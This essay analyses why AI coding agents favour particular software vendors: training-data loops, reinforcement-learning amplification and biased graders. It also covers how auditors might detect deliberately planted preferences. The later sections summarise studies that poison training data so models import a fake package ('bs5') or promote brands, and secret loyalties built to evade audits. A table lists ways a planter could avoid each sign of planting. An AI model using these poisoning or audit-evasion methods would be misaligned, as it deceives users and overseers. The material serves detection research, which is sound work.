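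The simplest explanation for the shift toward Chinese vendors is that Chinese text mentions them more often, but the size of the shift depended heavily on the product. Chinese vendors received 54% to 56% of each model's Chinese-language picks for text messages and push notifications, where the models' stated reason was that Google's notification service doesn't reach Android phones in China. For cloud hosting, they received only 7% to 14%, and Vercel stayed first with all three models, even though Alibaba runs a very large cloud business.

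This suggests that the models used the language to infer where the user's customers were and what would work there. Kimi and GLM gave separate advice for users inside and outside China in nearly 60% of Chinese answers, and Claude did so in 28%. None of them did so in more than 5% of English answers. The effect of frequency in the training text is hard to separate from reasoning here, because a model also learns from that text which services fail in China.

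The language of the question also affected whether two of the agents recommended their own makers. Asked in English which company's language model to build on, Kimi never chose its maker, Moonshot, and most often recommended Claude. In Chinese, it named Moonshot in 57% of answers and DeepSeek in 80%. GLM showed a similar split. That looks more like a pattern learned from text in each language than a general preference for the maker. Claude Code chose Anthropic in all 60 answers, across both languages, but each agent ran in its maker's own software, so the system prompt could be responsible. Running all three models in neutral software would help to test this.

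### When agents' code becomes training data

Agents publish code, and AI developers train new models on public code. Ong describes a loop in which a popular product appears often in the training data, agents pick it, and their code makes it even more common. Ong acknowledges that nobody at Amplifying has measured the whole loop. Gu and colleagues describe the same loop, which they infer from differences in success rates.

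The loop depends on agents picking the leading library more often than its share of their training data. Suppose 60% of new projects use Drizzle. Agents then start making the choice in 30% of new projects and always pick Drizzle, while people choose as before. Drizzle's share rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If people then copy the new split, the next round gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72, or about 80%. If agents had instead reproduced the proportions in their data and picked Drizzle 60% of the time, its share would have stayed at 60%.

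*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote more than 30% of the Python functions in US contributors' code by the end of 2024. Agents' near-unanimous picks in some categories are also well documented. But *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found 3,988 different outside packages across the 7,888 pull requests in which agents imported libraries, and agents seldom added a library the project didn't already have. Most of their code therefore repeats choices that someone made earlier, and the text it adds about those products is spread over thousands of them.

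Model makers don't disclose how much of this code they keep for training or how they weight it. The API-Ninjas experiment suggests that extra text can shift a model's picks, but it tested only a small model and a concentrated dose. Nobody has measured whether programmers adopt a product because agents keep installing it.

A preference could also spread more directly, if one maker trains its model on another model's answers. Ong and Vikati tested for this using 48 requests on which Claude Code and Codex had reliably disagreed. Kimi matched Claude's pick 22 times and Codex's 18 times, while GLM matched Claude's 11 times and Codex's 14 times. Neither leaned clearly towards Claude, but with so few requests the test could easily have missed a modest influence.

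Drizzle's rise is evidence against the strongest version of the self-reinforcing loop. Such a loop should have protected Prisma, which had a three-year head start and was still Sonnet 4.5's clear favourite, but Opus 4.6 never picked it.

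## Tracing a preference to reinforcement learning environments

Sonnet 4.5 usually chose Prisma and Opus 4.6 never did, although Amplifying lists the same training cutoff for both models. The difference may come from a later stage of training. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, because in that stage a model practises building software and a grader scores the result. The practice tasks can reward one product more often than another even if the people who assemble them have no opinion about Prisma.

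Reinforcement learning directly strengthens a choice of product only in tasks where the model makes one, and many tasks don't offer a choice. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 coding environments, which the company built from real bug reports and feature requests paired with the pull requests that resolved them. An agent repairing a Django site doesn't choose Django, but it gets practice with it, which can matter later in a task that starts from an empty folder. If the agent's Django attempts in that task pass more often than its FastAPI attempts, the algorithm will reinforce the choice of Django along with everything else in those attempts.

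### Advantages that nobody planned

Uneven coverage therefore makes the model better at using the products it practises with, and the better results then lead it to choose them. The model may also get worse at using products missing from the tasks. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model on agent tasks alone lowered its scores in areas the training didn't target, in some cases by ten points or more. Those areas included programming puzzles and calls to outside functions, so it is only a guess that skill with a database missing from the tasks would decline too.

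A product can also start with an advantage from pretraining. In *ADK Arena* (2026), a model wrote agents in 51 competing frameworks, some of which, such as LangChain, were much better represented in its training data than others. Even without documentation or source code, a third of the agents (136 of 408) actually used the assigned framework. *ADK Arena* attributes this to the model's memory of popular frameworks. If a model remembers one library well enough to pass the tests and its rival only vaguely, reinforcement learning will increase the first library's advantage.

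The sandbox can favour a product too. Without internet access, an agent can't reach a hosted database or open an account with one. It can still use SQLite, which keeps the whole database in a local file, or write its own code. Training in such sandboxes would push a model towards custom code, whose share roughly doubled between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. But better programming ability might also explain the increase, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

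Preinstalled packages have a smaller advantage of the same kind. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with either of two libraries once they are installed. If one is already in the sandbox and installing the other fails one time in 16, the agent's success rate with the other drops to 75%.

Tests can exclude a product without anyone intending it. Hunt's *Convex Evals* reproduces a task from a test suite for Convex, a hosted database and backend. The task is to write six empty backend functions, and the grader compares the result with a reference written for Convex. The printed text doesn't mention Convex, so if a model saw only that text, it would have no indication of which backend was required. An equally good backend on PostgreSQL would fail. That makes sense in a test of Convex skills, but the same thing can happen by accident when someone writes an open-ended request and then bases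 the tests on their own solution.

A grader that accepts every working product can still score some higher than others. *RLPF* (2026) compares a model trained to write correct code with one trained to write code that is both correct and fast. The two were correct about equally often, but many of the first model's programs were slow, while about 85% of the second's correct programs beat the speed baseline. The speed reward changed which correct programs the model wrote. Someone who adds a speed bonus to a set of web tasks is probably not thinking about vendors, but the bonus will favour whichever framework starts fastest.

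Makers of coding agents often use a model to judge qualities such as clear code or an attractive page, and that model can be biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines biases in models that score answers and looks for their origins in those models' training data. If most of the good websites in a judging model's training data were built with Tailwind, the model might score a Tailwind site slightly higher than its quality warrants.

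### How a small gap becomes a strong preference

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a near-monopoly. Makers often train a model to earn as much reward as possible minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and R(y) is the reward for answer y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the size of the penalty.

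*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so the quantity R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Writing this out for two products, A and B, with average rewards r_A and r_B, and rearranging gives:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

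Suppose attempts with A succeed 80% of the time and attempts with B 75%, and each success earns a reward of 1. The table shows how often the trained model would pick A for three values of β.

| β | Odds of A over B multiplied by | A's share, starting at 50% | A's share, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 12.2 | 92% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |

With β at 0.01, a model that initially chose a product one time in ten ends up choosing it almost every time, because attempts using it succeeded five percentage points more often.

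*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also shows that when two answers earn the same reward, their starting odds stay the same, however small β is, because the exponential equals 1. So if Drizzle and Prisma always earned the same reward, this kind of training would neither create a favourite nor remove one left by pretraining.

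A fixed penalty can't rule out a near-monopoly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that when the gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best one. If two products start with equal probability, product A's share passes 99% when the gap divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. With a gap of 0.05, this happens when β is below about 0.011.

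Some training runs use no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this push. Without a penalty, even a tiny gap would lead the model to choose the same option every time if training ran for long enough.

### What the formula assumes

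The gap of 0.05 can arise even if A is better in only a minority of tasks. Let A be SQLite and B be Marlstone, the invented hosted database, and take 1,000 training tasks. In 800 of them, the model succeeds 80% of the time with either product. In the other 200, an unreliable network sometimes cuts the connection to Marlstone, so its success rate drops to 55% while SQLite's stays at 80%. Marlstone's average is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% = 75%, which is 5 points below SQLite's. With that gap and β = 0.02, the trained model chooses SQLite 92% of the time.

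That result assumes, above all, that the model can't distinguish the 200 tasks from the 800. If it can, the formula applies to each group separately. In the 800 ordinary tasks the rewards are equal, so the model still splits its picks evenly. In the other 200, the odds of SQLite rise by a factor of exp(0.25/0.02), about 270,000, so the model picks it almost every time. SQLite's share across all 1,000 tasks is then 60%, but a user with a reliable connection would notice no change.

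The formula also treats the success rates as fixed. This is reasonable when the model can avoid a failure only by choosing the other product, as with a connection that drops at random. But training can also teach the model to use B better. Suppose training eliminated every failed attempt and changed nothing else. Out of 100 attempts with each product, 80 with A and 75 with B would remain. These all earn the same reward, so their relative odds would stay the same, and A would end up with only 52% of the picks.

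The same success rates can thus lead to 52% or 92%, depending on what the model can learn. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect more than 52%. It argues that a real network often can't represent the original model with only the failures removed, and that with a small β, training tends to settle on a shrinking set of successful answers instead.

The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. The β in a published recipe also isn't directly comparable to the β in the table, because algorithms differ in how they rescale rewards and average the penalty over tokens.

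### Can the model tell the tasks apart?

Two experiments on mathematics problems support opposite answers. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on several sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model that had learned three formats switched almost entirely to one of them during its first pass through the problems. Raising the penalty for diverging from the pretrained model from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some answers in another format and had little effect on accuracy.

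Reinforcement learning usually moved models to the most accurate format, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in format X and 28% in format Y, and reinforcement learning moved it to Y. The researchers then trained another model with twice as much X in its pretraining data. It began with a similar split, and Y was still more accurate initially, but the model converged on X and finished less accurate than the first. The formula doesn't predict this result. When a format gains an early lead, the model practises it more, which may be enough to keep it ahead. If the same is true of products, a model may come out of reinforcement learning favouring one that didn't work best.

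Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model could keep two strategies and use each where it worked. They used two types of arithmetic problem: "evaluation" problems, which give a starting number and a list of operations to carry out, and "inversion" problems, which give the result and require the model to find the starting number. The researchers first taught a model to choose at random between working forwards and backwards on both types. Working forwards suits evaluation and working backwards suits inversion, so the model at first picked the wrong method half the time. After reinforcement learning with β at 0.05, it solved at least 95% of each type, mainly because it had learned which method suited each.

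When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, forward solutions made up the same share of the model's answers. A model that couldn't distinguish the two types of problem would have used forward reasoning almost every time in the 90% case. The skewed mix changed how often the model used each method, but not which method it used for a given problem.

Choosing between Drizzle and Prisma in an empty project looks more like the first experiment, because both can do the job and the prompt "add a database" doesn't show which one a hidden test will favour. Choosing between SQLite and a hosted service may be closer to the second, because a coding agent can test the network before it decides. A preference learned in closed sandboxes might therefore appear only in projects without internet access, while one learned from a library-specific test would be more likely to appear everywhere.

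### What is public about real training tasks

Estimating the gap for real products would require knowing how often each one appears in the tasks and how well attempts using it do. The public information is mostly about scale. GLM-5's environments cover thousands of repositories in nine programming languages, and Z.ai also generated artificial terminal tasks for agents. *The Ultimate Guide to RL Environments*, by adithyask, reports that MiniMax M2.5 was trained on hundreds of thousands of real-world environments and that Alibaba ran 20,000 environments in parallel for Qwen3-Coder, though the latter figure describes computing capacity and not necessarily the number of different tasks. At this scale, nobody is likely to have checked which vendor each task favours.

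Open collections of environments are easier to audit. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the Environments Hub, a public registry where outsiders can contribute tasks. Each environment is a separate Python package that can specify exact versions of its dependencies. A researcher could list those packages, read the tests and count how many assume a particular library. A vendor could also contribute tasks built around its own product, either to improve agents' skills or to make agents choose the product more often.

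Model makers also buy training tasks. Dataconomy mentions a reported Anthropic plan to spend more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments. *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, by andersonbcdefg, describes the most obvious kind as a copy of a popular website or business tool, such as DoorDash, Amazon or the project tracker Linear, in which the model learns to click through a job. Training in a copy of Linear gives the model no choice of project tracker, but if the practice carries over to the real product, the model will do better with Linear than with a rival nobody copied.

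The buyers don't always use the tasks for reinforcement learning. Founders of environment companies told Epoch AI that they can't always see how their products are used, and one couldn't tell how much customers ran reinforcement learning and how much they just collected good solutions for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning roughly reproduces the mix of products in those solutions, so the exponential formula doesn't apply to it.

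Tasks can also come from customers' own work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that environment makers have to build most tasks from scratch, but that companies such as Cursor can select useful data from their users. A model trained this way would practise with whatever products those users already have, including those that earlier agents picked for them.

### Tests written by vendors

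Several vendors now publish tests of how well agents use their products. These tests have the same parts as a reinforcement learning environment, so a model maker could use them for training with few changes. Ong lists "eval partnerships" as one way large vendors can become a model maker's default.

Stripe's example is the most detailed. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes 11 environments with realistic code, databases and test keys for Stripe's API. A closed sandbox would make it hard for an agent to open an account, but the keys let it make pretend payments without one. Some graders then check that the right object exists in Stripe's system, so an agent that used a rival payment service would fail those checks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that covered both the server and the web page.

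In one run, an agent had to complete a test purchase and was free to choose the payment method. It completed the checkout with Link, Stripe's digital wallet. If this had been a training run, the algorithm would have reinforced the use of Link along with the rest of the attempt, although nobody had asked the agent to use it.

Liang and Ho thank Anthropic for "its collaboration on agentic evals", but this doesn't mean that Anthropic trained on Stripe's tasks. Claude Code often chooses Stripe, but that isn't evidence of such training, because Stripe is also very common in public code.

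In July, Supabase (2026) open-sourced its tests, which run agents against a real copy of its software. Fixed checks decide most questions, such as whether a user can read data that should be private, and a model judges those that require interpretation. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed every app-building task without extra instructions from Supabase. Supabase let agents retry once after a failure, which raises the scores a little.

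Scores on such tests are rising quickly. On the leaderboard that Next.js publishes for its own framework, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 36% of tasks when tested in April 2026. Five newer agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pass all of them. This exaggerates the improvement, because the leaderboard counts recently added tasks as failures for older models that never attempted them. The newer models may have been trained on similar tasks, or they may just be better at programming in general. A model's maker could find out by testing a framework that is about as well known but has no published tests. If scores there have risen as much, training on Next.js tasks is probably not the reason for the improvement.

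*Agents on Rails* (Rails Foundation, 2026) describes a similar project, which the foundation paid for. The project compares agents on code that already uses Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Like the Stripe and Supabase tests, it measures how well an agent works with a product rather than whether the agent would choose it. Convex has also compared its product with others, and Hunt writes that Convex did better in the company's benchmarks for building complete apps. A vendor's benchmark of its own product is weak evidence of quality. But if a model maker trained a model on tasks where Convex had a similar advantage, and left the choice of product open, the model would learn to choose Convex.

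Vendors' complaints suggest that training hasn't yet taught models to use what vendors now recommend. Stripe says in its *Developer keynote* that agents keep recommending PaymentIntents, an older and more complicated way to take payments, and blames outdated training data. Supabase found that agents wrote login checks by hand with an established library instead of using a newer one made for the purpose. Reinforcement learning on the vendors' current tests should have weakened these habits, so they probably come from pretraining, at least in the models the vendors tested.

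Vendors can also improve results without changing a model's weights. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that an 8 KB index of documentation in a project's guidance file raised the pass rate to 100% on tasks that used new Next.js features, compared with at most 79% for skills. A test of the effect of training should therefore be run without such files.

### Comparing models before and after

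The most direct test is to compare a model's picks before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can do this when a developer releases a copy of the model (a checkpoint) from each stage of training. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) made this comparison for consumer brands, using three families of open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B.

Parikh began with 102 finished models and 42 kinds of product, from soft drinks to cloud providers. Models usually named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then to say which they would choose. The most common answer changed this way in 26 of the 42 categories. Parikh then gave the checkpoints short lists for those 26 categories and measured how strongly each checkpoint preferred the recommended brand to the famous one.

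Fine-tuning on sample answers made little difference to the recommended brand's share. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO raised the brand's share by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. In Tulu, for example, the share was 58% after fine-tuning, 69% after DPO and 68% after reinforcement learning.

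Those figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to each brand. When Parikh had the models write out their choices from lists they had generated themselves, the recommended brand gained 6 percentage points during reinforcement learning in both OLMo 3 7B (from 36% to 42%) and Tulu (from 49% to 55%). OLMo 3.1 32B didn't change. Gains that small could be chance, but they make it harder to conclude that reinforcement learning had no effect.

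In the 260,000 pairs of DPO data for OLMo 3, the answer marked as better recommended one of the 26 brands only three times, so counting products in a training set can miss the source of a preference. Parikh suspects the preferences came from the models that rated the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's data, and in categories where GPT-4o and Tulu originally favoured different brands, DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's favourite by 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14. Parikh had to identify GPT-4o's favourites using a later version than the one that rated the answers. The OLMo models showed no similar shift, but no single model had rated all their data.

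This is the best available evidence that a judge's taste can pass into another model's recommendations. It may not apply to coding agents, because the models were answering short questions, not writing code. The small effect of reinforcement learning also doesn't rule out coding environments as a source of preferences, because the formula predicts no change if the tasks in that stage never rewarded one brand over another.

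Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for products chosen in code. An inexpensive first step would be to run Ong and Vikati's requests on each of Parikh's checkpoints, using the same agent software, and record the primary picks. Base models can't follow instructions, so they would need half-written files to complete instead. Small models may struggle to finish agent tasks, in which case their first import or install command would have to count as the pick.

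If the picks changed, researchers could look for the cause with a controlled training experiment. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studies a different question, but its design is useful here. It compares fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. The earlier stages use balanced data, so most models reach the last stage with no strong preference. Any preference that then appears in those models must come from the last stage.

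For products, the researcher would start with a model that picks A and B equally often and train three copies, each on a different set of tasks. In the first set, both products succeed equally often. In the second, B has a hidden 25-point disadvantage in a fifth of the tasks. The third has the same disadvantage, but the project's files show which tasks are affected. Each copy then receives new requests in which neither product has an advantage. At β = 0.02, the formula predicts that A will get 50% of the picks from the first copy, 92% from the second and 50% from the third.

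The researcher should repeat the training from several random starting points, since small differences in Zhao and colleagues' experiment changed which format became dominant. The researcher should also swap A and B in case the model has an undetected bias towards one of them. Running each copy both as an agent and as a plain code writer would test whether reinforcement learning helps to explain why Catal and colleagues found larger biases in agent runs. Model makers could run a simpler version now by counting the picks made by checkpoints they already have from before and after their own reinforcement learning.

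## Judging whether a preference was planted

Suppose a maker compares its checkpoints and finds that its agent started to favour Marlstone during reinforcement learning. Further experiments might trace the preference to one batch of training tasks, but the maker still wouldn't know whether someone had chosen those tasks to sell databases. A planted loyalty requires both intent and secrecy, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines "secret loyalties" in much the same way.

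### Planting a package on purpose

Experiments leave little doubt that planting is possible. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added a small number of biased examples to the fine-tuning data of Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google. One test involved Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages, which programs normally import from a package called bs4. After the training, the model imported it from "bs5", a stand-in for an unverified package, in 58% of its answers, while a model trained on clean data never did. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on the first model's answers, and it used bs5 in 77% of cases.

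Contractors could plant a preference through training data. Companies buy fine-tuning examples from outside firms, which may employ thousands of remote workers with little supervision. A worker who keeps adding a favourite library to these examples can always call it a matter of taste.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a less direct way to get the same result. The researchers altered 1% of a set of coding examples, none of which involved collecting data from web pages. The trained model then imported bs5 in 98% of programs that did collect data from web pages. A search of the training data for web-page examples would have found nothing wrong.

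In both experiments the effect was easy to measure because an untouched model never imports bs5. A planted preference that raised Drizzle's share of picks from 60% to 80% would be much harder to spot, because that share already varies a good deal between models.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted preference even when its tasks and rewards are clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) first used fine-tuning examples to teach a model to consult a server they controlled. The server mostly gave correct answers, so ordinary training rewarded the model for consulting it and also reinforced the product recommendations that came with the answers. During training, the share of answers about 3D printers in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B mentioned the brand Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while its previous favourite, Creality,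 fell from 64% to 21%. In a related test, the share of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% in a control model without the planted examples.

The brand promotion failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy what looked like an advertisement. That is encouraging, but the model would not have the same reason to refuse to copy a sample project that happens to use Marlstone.

A model maker might even welcome training data that plants a preference if the data also raises benchmark scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built training sets that planted a hidden behaviour and also raised the model's score on a public benchmark. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the planted behaviour appeared in at least 82% of the held-out cases meant to trigger it. The study planted behaviours such as refusing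 harmless questions, so it is not direct evidence about product preferences. But firms that sell reinforcement learning environments are also selling higher scores, and a buyer who checks only the score would miss a planted behaviour of this kind.

### What auditors found

Automatic filters did badly in these experiments. Chaudhari and colleagues planted advertisements for an invented shop, and a common filter that discards text that is improbable according to a language model scored the biased examples as more natural than the ordinary ones. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard knowledge tests. Lai and colleagues had Claude Haiku search training transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and only one of its 22 flags was correct. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the planted behaviour.

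Questioning the finished model can also fail to reveal a planted preference. Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained models to favour one politician, but only in conversations with users who held certain extreme views. They tried five ways of exposing this preference through conversation or unusual prompts. None worked until they told the auditor which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

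Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying 100 random training conversations were. Five of the seven top-rated conversations were plants when one conversation in eight was planted, as was one of the three top-rated when the rate was one in 32. The numbers are small, and the planted conversations encouraged political violence, which any reader would find alarming. Several hundred tidy web projects that all use Marlstone would each look fine alone. An auditor would have to count products across the whole set to notice them, and Parikh's brand study showed that even counting can fail.

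*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of models with planted behaviours. The researchers gave each of its 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. An automated investigator could talk to each model and then make ten guesses about what was hidden. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

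Two of the 14 behaviours resemble vendor bias. The investigator reliably found the models that promoted themselves, because the self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers. It rarely found the models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. A tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation raised the success rate to 14 or 15 runs out of 16 for two of these models, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The same tool might reveal a vendor preference that appears only for certain customers, though nobody seems to have tried this on a coding agent.

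### Seven signs and their weaknesses

An auditor of product choices usually has no access to the training data and has to work from signs like these.

| Sign | If someone planted the preference | If it is an accident | How a planter could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who benefits had access to training | Always true, at least indirectly | Often true as well | Work through a contractor |
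| Excess over control models | Likely | Common | Keep the excess small |
| Onset after a deal | Begins with the first model trained after the deal | May coincide with a new model or new documentation | Wait, or build up slowly |
| Dependence on a trigger, such as a customer's name | Likely if the planter wants secrecy | Rare, unless the name carries information | Use no trigger, or an obscure one |
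| Persistence against explicit instructions | Possible | Happens when a model rewrites too much | Let the user's instructions win |
| Reasons that misstate the cause | Likely | Also likely | Choose a vendor with real advantages |
| Absence from sibling models | Likely if the plant affects one model's late training | Likely if the bias arose late | Plant it in a base the siblings share |

Planting a preference requires access to the model's training, so ruling out access would nearly rule out planting, but finding access is only weak evidence of planting. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Musk founded xAI, so the apparent beneficiary was very close to the training. The company nevertheless called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's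 knowledge of who had made it.

Motive is harder to judge than access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, don't count financially motivated groups among the likely attackers, because tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and pays worse than ransomware. That reasoning applies more to criminals than to vendors. A firm that sells training tasks already has the skill and the access, and a database company can gain a customer every time an agent picks its product.

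A model may favour a company's products more than control models do because it believes that company made it, without anyone having planted the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told a model that it was a different company's product, its preference switched to that company. This happened even with Ramp AI, an invented company that could not have planted anything. The study compared attitudes towards company names, so an auditor would have to repeat it with code, for example by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash in the system prompt that Amazon had made it and then rerunning VIBench. If the excess for Google shrank and one for Amazon appeared, the model's belief about who made it would explain the excess better than a plant would. If nothing changed, the cause could still be a plant or long practice with Google's services.

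An auditor can compare a model's picks before and after a deal or an acquisition, such as OpenAI's purchase of Statsig or Anthropic's of Bun. But picks change a lot between models for no obvious reason, as Vercel's fall in the browser app showed. A rise after a deal is evidence of a planted preference only if it is unusual compared with changes in other categories over the same period, and if other makers' models don't show it too. The second condition matters because news of a deal also produces articles and tutorials, which end up in everybody's training data.

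Dependence on a trigger would be the strongest sign of planting, because it's hard to see why an accident would make an agent choose Marlstone for one particular customer. But if a bank is known to run on Azure, an agent has good reason to suggest Azure when the bank's name appears, just as agents suggested different vendors when the request was in Chinese. The auditor should therefore substitute the names of other customers of the same size, industry and country. Lamerton and Roger did something similar with politicians, and their models kept to the right one at least 99% of the time. A cruder version, trained without counterexamples, also activated for other politicians in 19% of cases, so a carelessly planted preference might also appear for names other than its target.

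Finding the trigger takes a lot of agent time. With 50 vendors and 40 possible triggers, there are 2,000 combinations, and testing each one 20 times takes 40,000 runs. At the pace of Ong and Vikati's survey, that would take about 41 days.

An agent that replaces a product it was told to keep may just rewrite too much, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The useful test is whether it does this in one direction only. The auditor gives the agent a PostgreSQL project with an instruction to keep PostgreSQL, then a Marlstone project with an instruction to keep Marlstone. If the agent disobeys only the first instruction, a general tendency to rewrite doesn't fully explain the result. If it obeys both, that's weak evidence that no preference was planted, because someone who planted one would lose little by letting the agent obey the few users who name a product.

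Asking the agent for its reasons helps least. A model has no reliable record of its own training, so it may give a false reason for an accidental preference as easily as for a planted one. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how a model's values silently shape its answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a post to estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, its estimate was about 3.2% higher if the post tagged Anthropic than if it tagged another company. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower if the post tagged Google. Confessions are also unreliable. When one of the tools in *AuditBench* adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

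Comparing models from the same company gives mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have opposite biases in directly written code, which counts against a company-wide plan but would fit a preference planted in one model, or a quirk of its training. Models can also share a preference that was planted in only one of them, because companies often train small models on a larger model's answers. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training made the bias stronger.

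### Putting a number on suspicion

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence like this. It multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the sign is under planting than under accident:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{planted})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{accident})}$$

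Suppose the auditor starts with a 1% probability that the preference was planted, or odds of 1 to 99. The auditor then finds that the model favours its own maker's services more than the controls do. If this is three times as likely when a preference is planted as when it is not, the odds rise to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Next, the auditor finds that a particular customer's name strengthens the preference. If that is twenty times as likely when a preference is planted, the odds rise to 60 to 99, or about 38%.

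Every number in this example is invented. If the starting probability that the preference was planted is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same two signs raise it to less than 6%, and if it is 5%, they raise it to 76%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two signs are independent, given whether the preference was planted. If the excess exists only because the trigger keeps going off during the test, multiplying counts the same evidence twice, and the answer for a 1% start should be about 17%.

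Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that a preference wasn't planted. Suppose 40% of planted preferences depend on a trigger the auditor can find, compared with 2% of accidental ones. These figures would give a ratio of twenty for finding a trigger. The ratio for finding none would be 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6, which lowers the 3% probability of planting to a little under 2%.

Real ratios would have to come from models whose history the researchers know. The *AuditBench* models are a start, but all 56 have something planted, and a ratio also depends on how often a sign appears in models with nothing planted. If a test flags 58 of 100 planted models, its ratio is 29 when it flags 2 of 100 unplanted ones, but only 2.9 when it flags 20. The unplanted models must also have ordinary accidental favourites, or the test would only distinguish models with preferences from models without them.

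*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers a suitable design for this. The researchers pretrained small models on measured doses of text that favoured one of two rivals, then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to sentences favouring that rival than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Someone could repeat the experiment with Drizzle and Prisma, adding models that got their preference from an ordinary uneven mix of tutorials for comparison.

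An auditor can also build a copy of the suspected model. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that hosts a model, charges by the token and may have secretly trained the model to give longer answers. The auditor knows the original model and the suspected incentive, so it trains its own long-winded version and tests whether the hosted model is closer to that version or to the original, while limiting how often it accuses an honest company. To check for a planted product preference, the auditor would reward a copy of the original for choosing Marlstone. But the method needs the original model, which makers of commercial agents rarely release. It would also flag a model whose preference for Marlstone came accidentally from lopsided training tasks.

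### Two hundred tests, ten false alarms

An auditor who doesn't know where to look will test many models in many categories. Testing 20 models in ten categories takes 200 tests, and at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will come up positive even if no model has an unusual preference.

If two of the 200 cases were planted preferences, a test that caught 80% of plants would raise 1.6 correct alarms on average. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other cases, the auditor could expect 9.9 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

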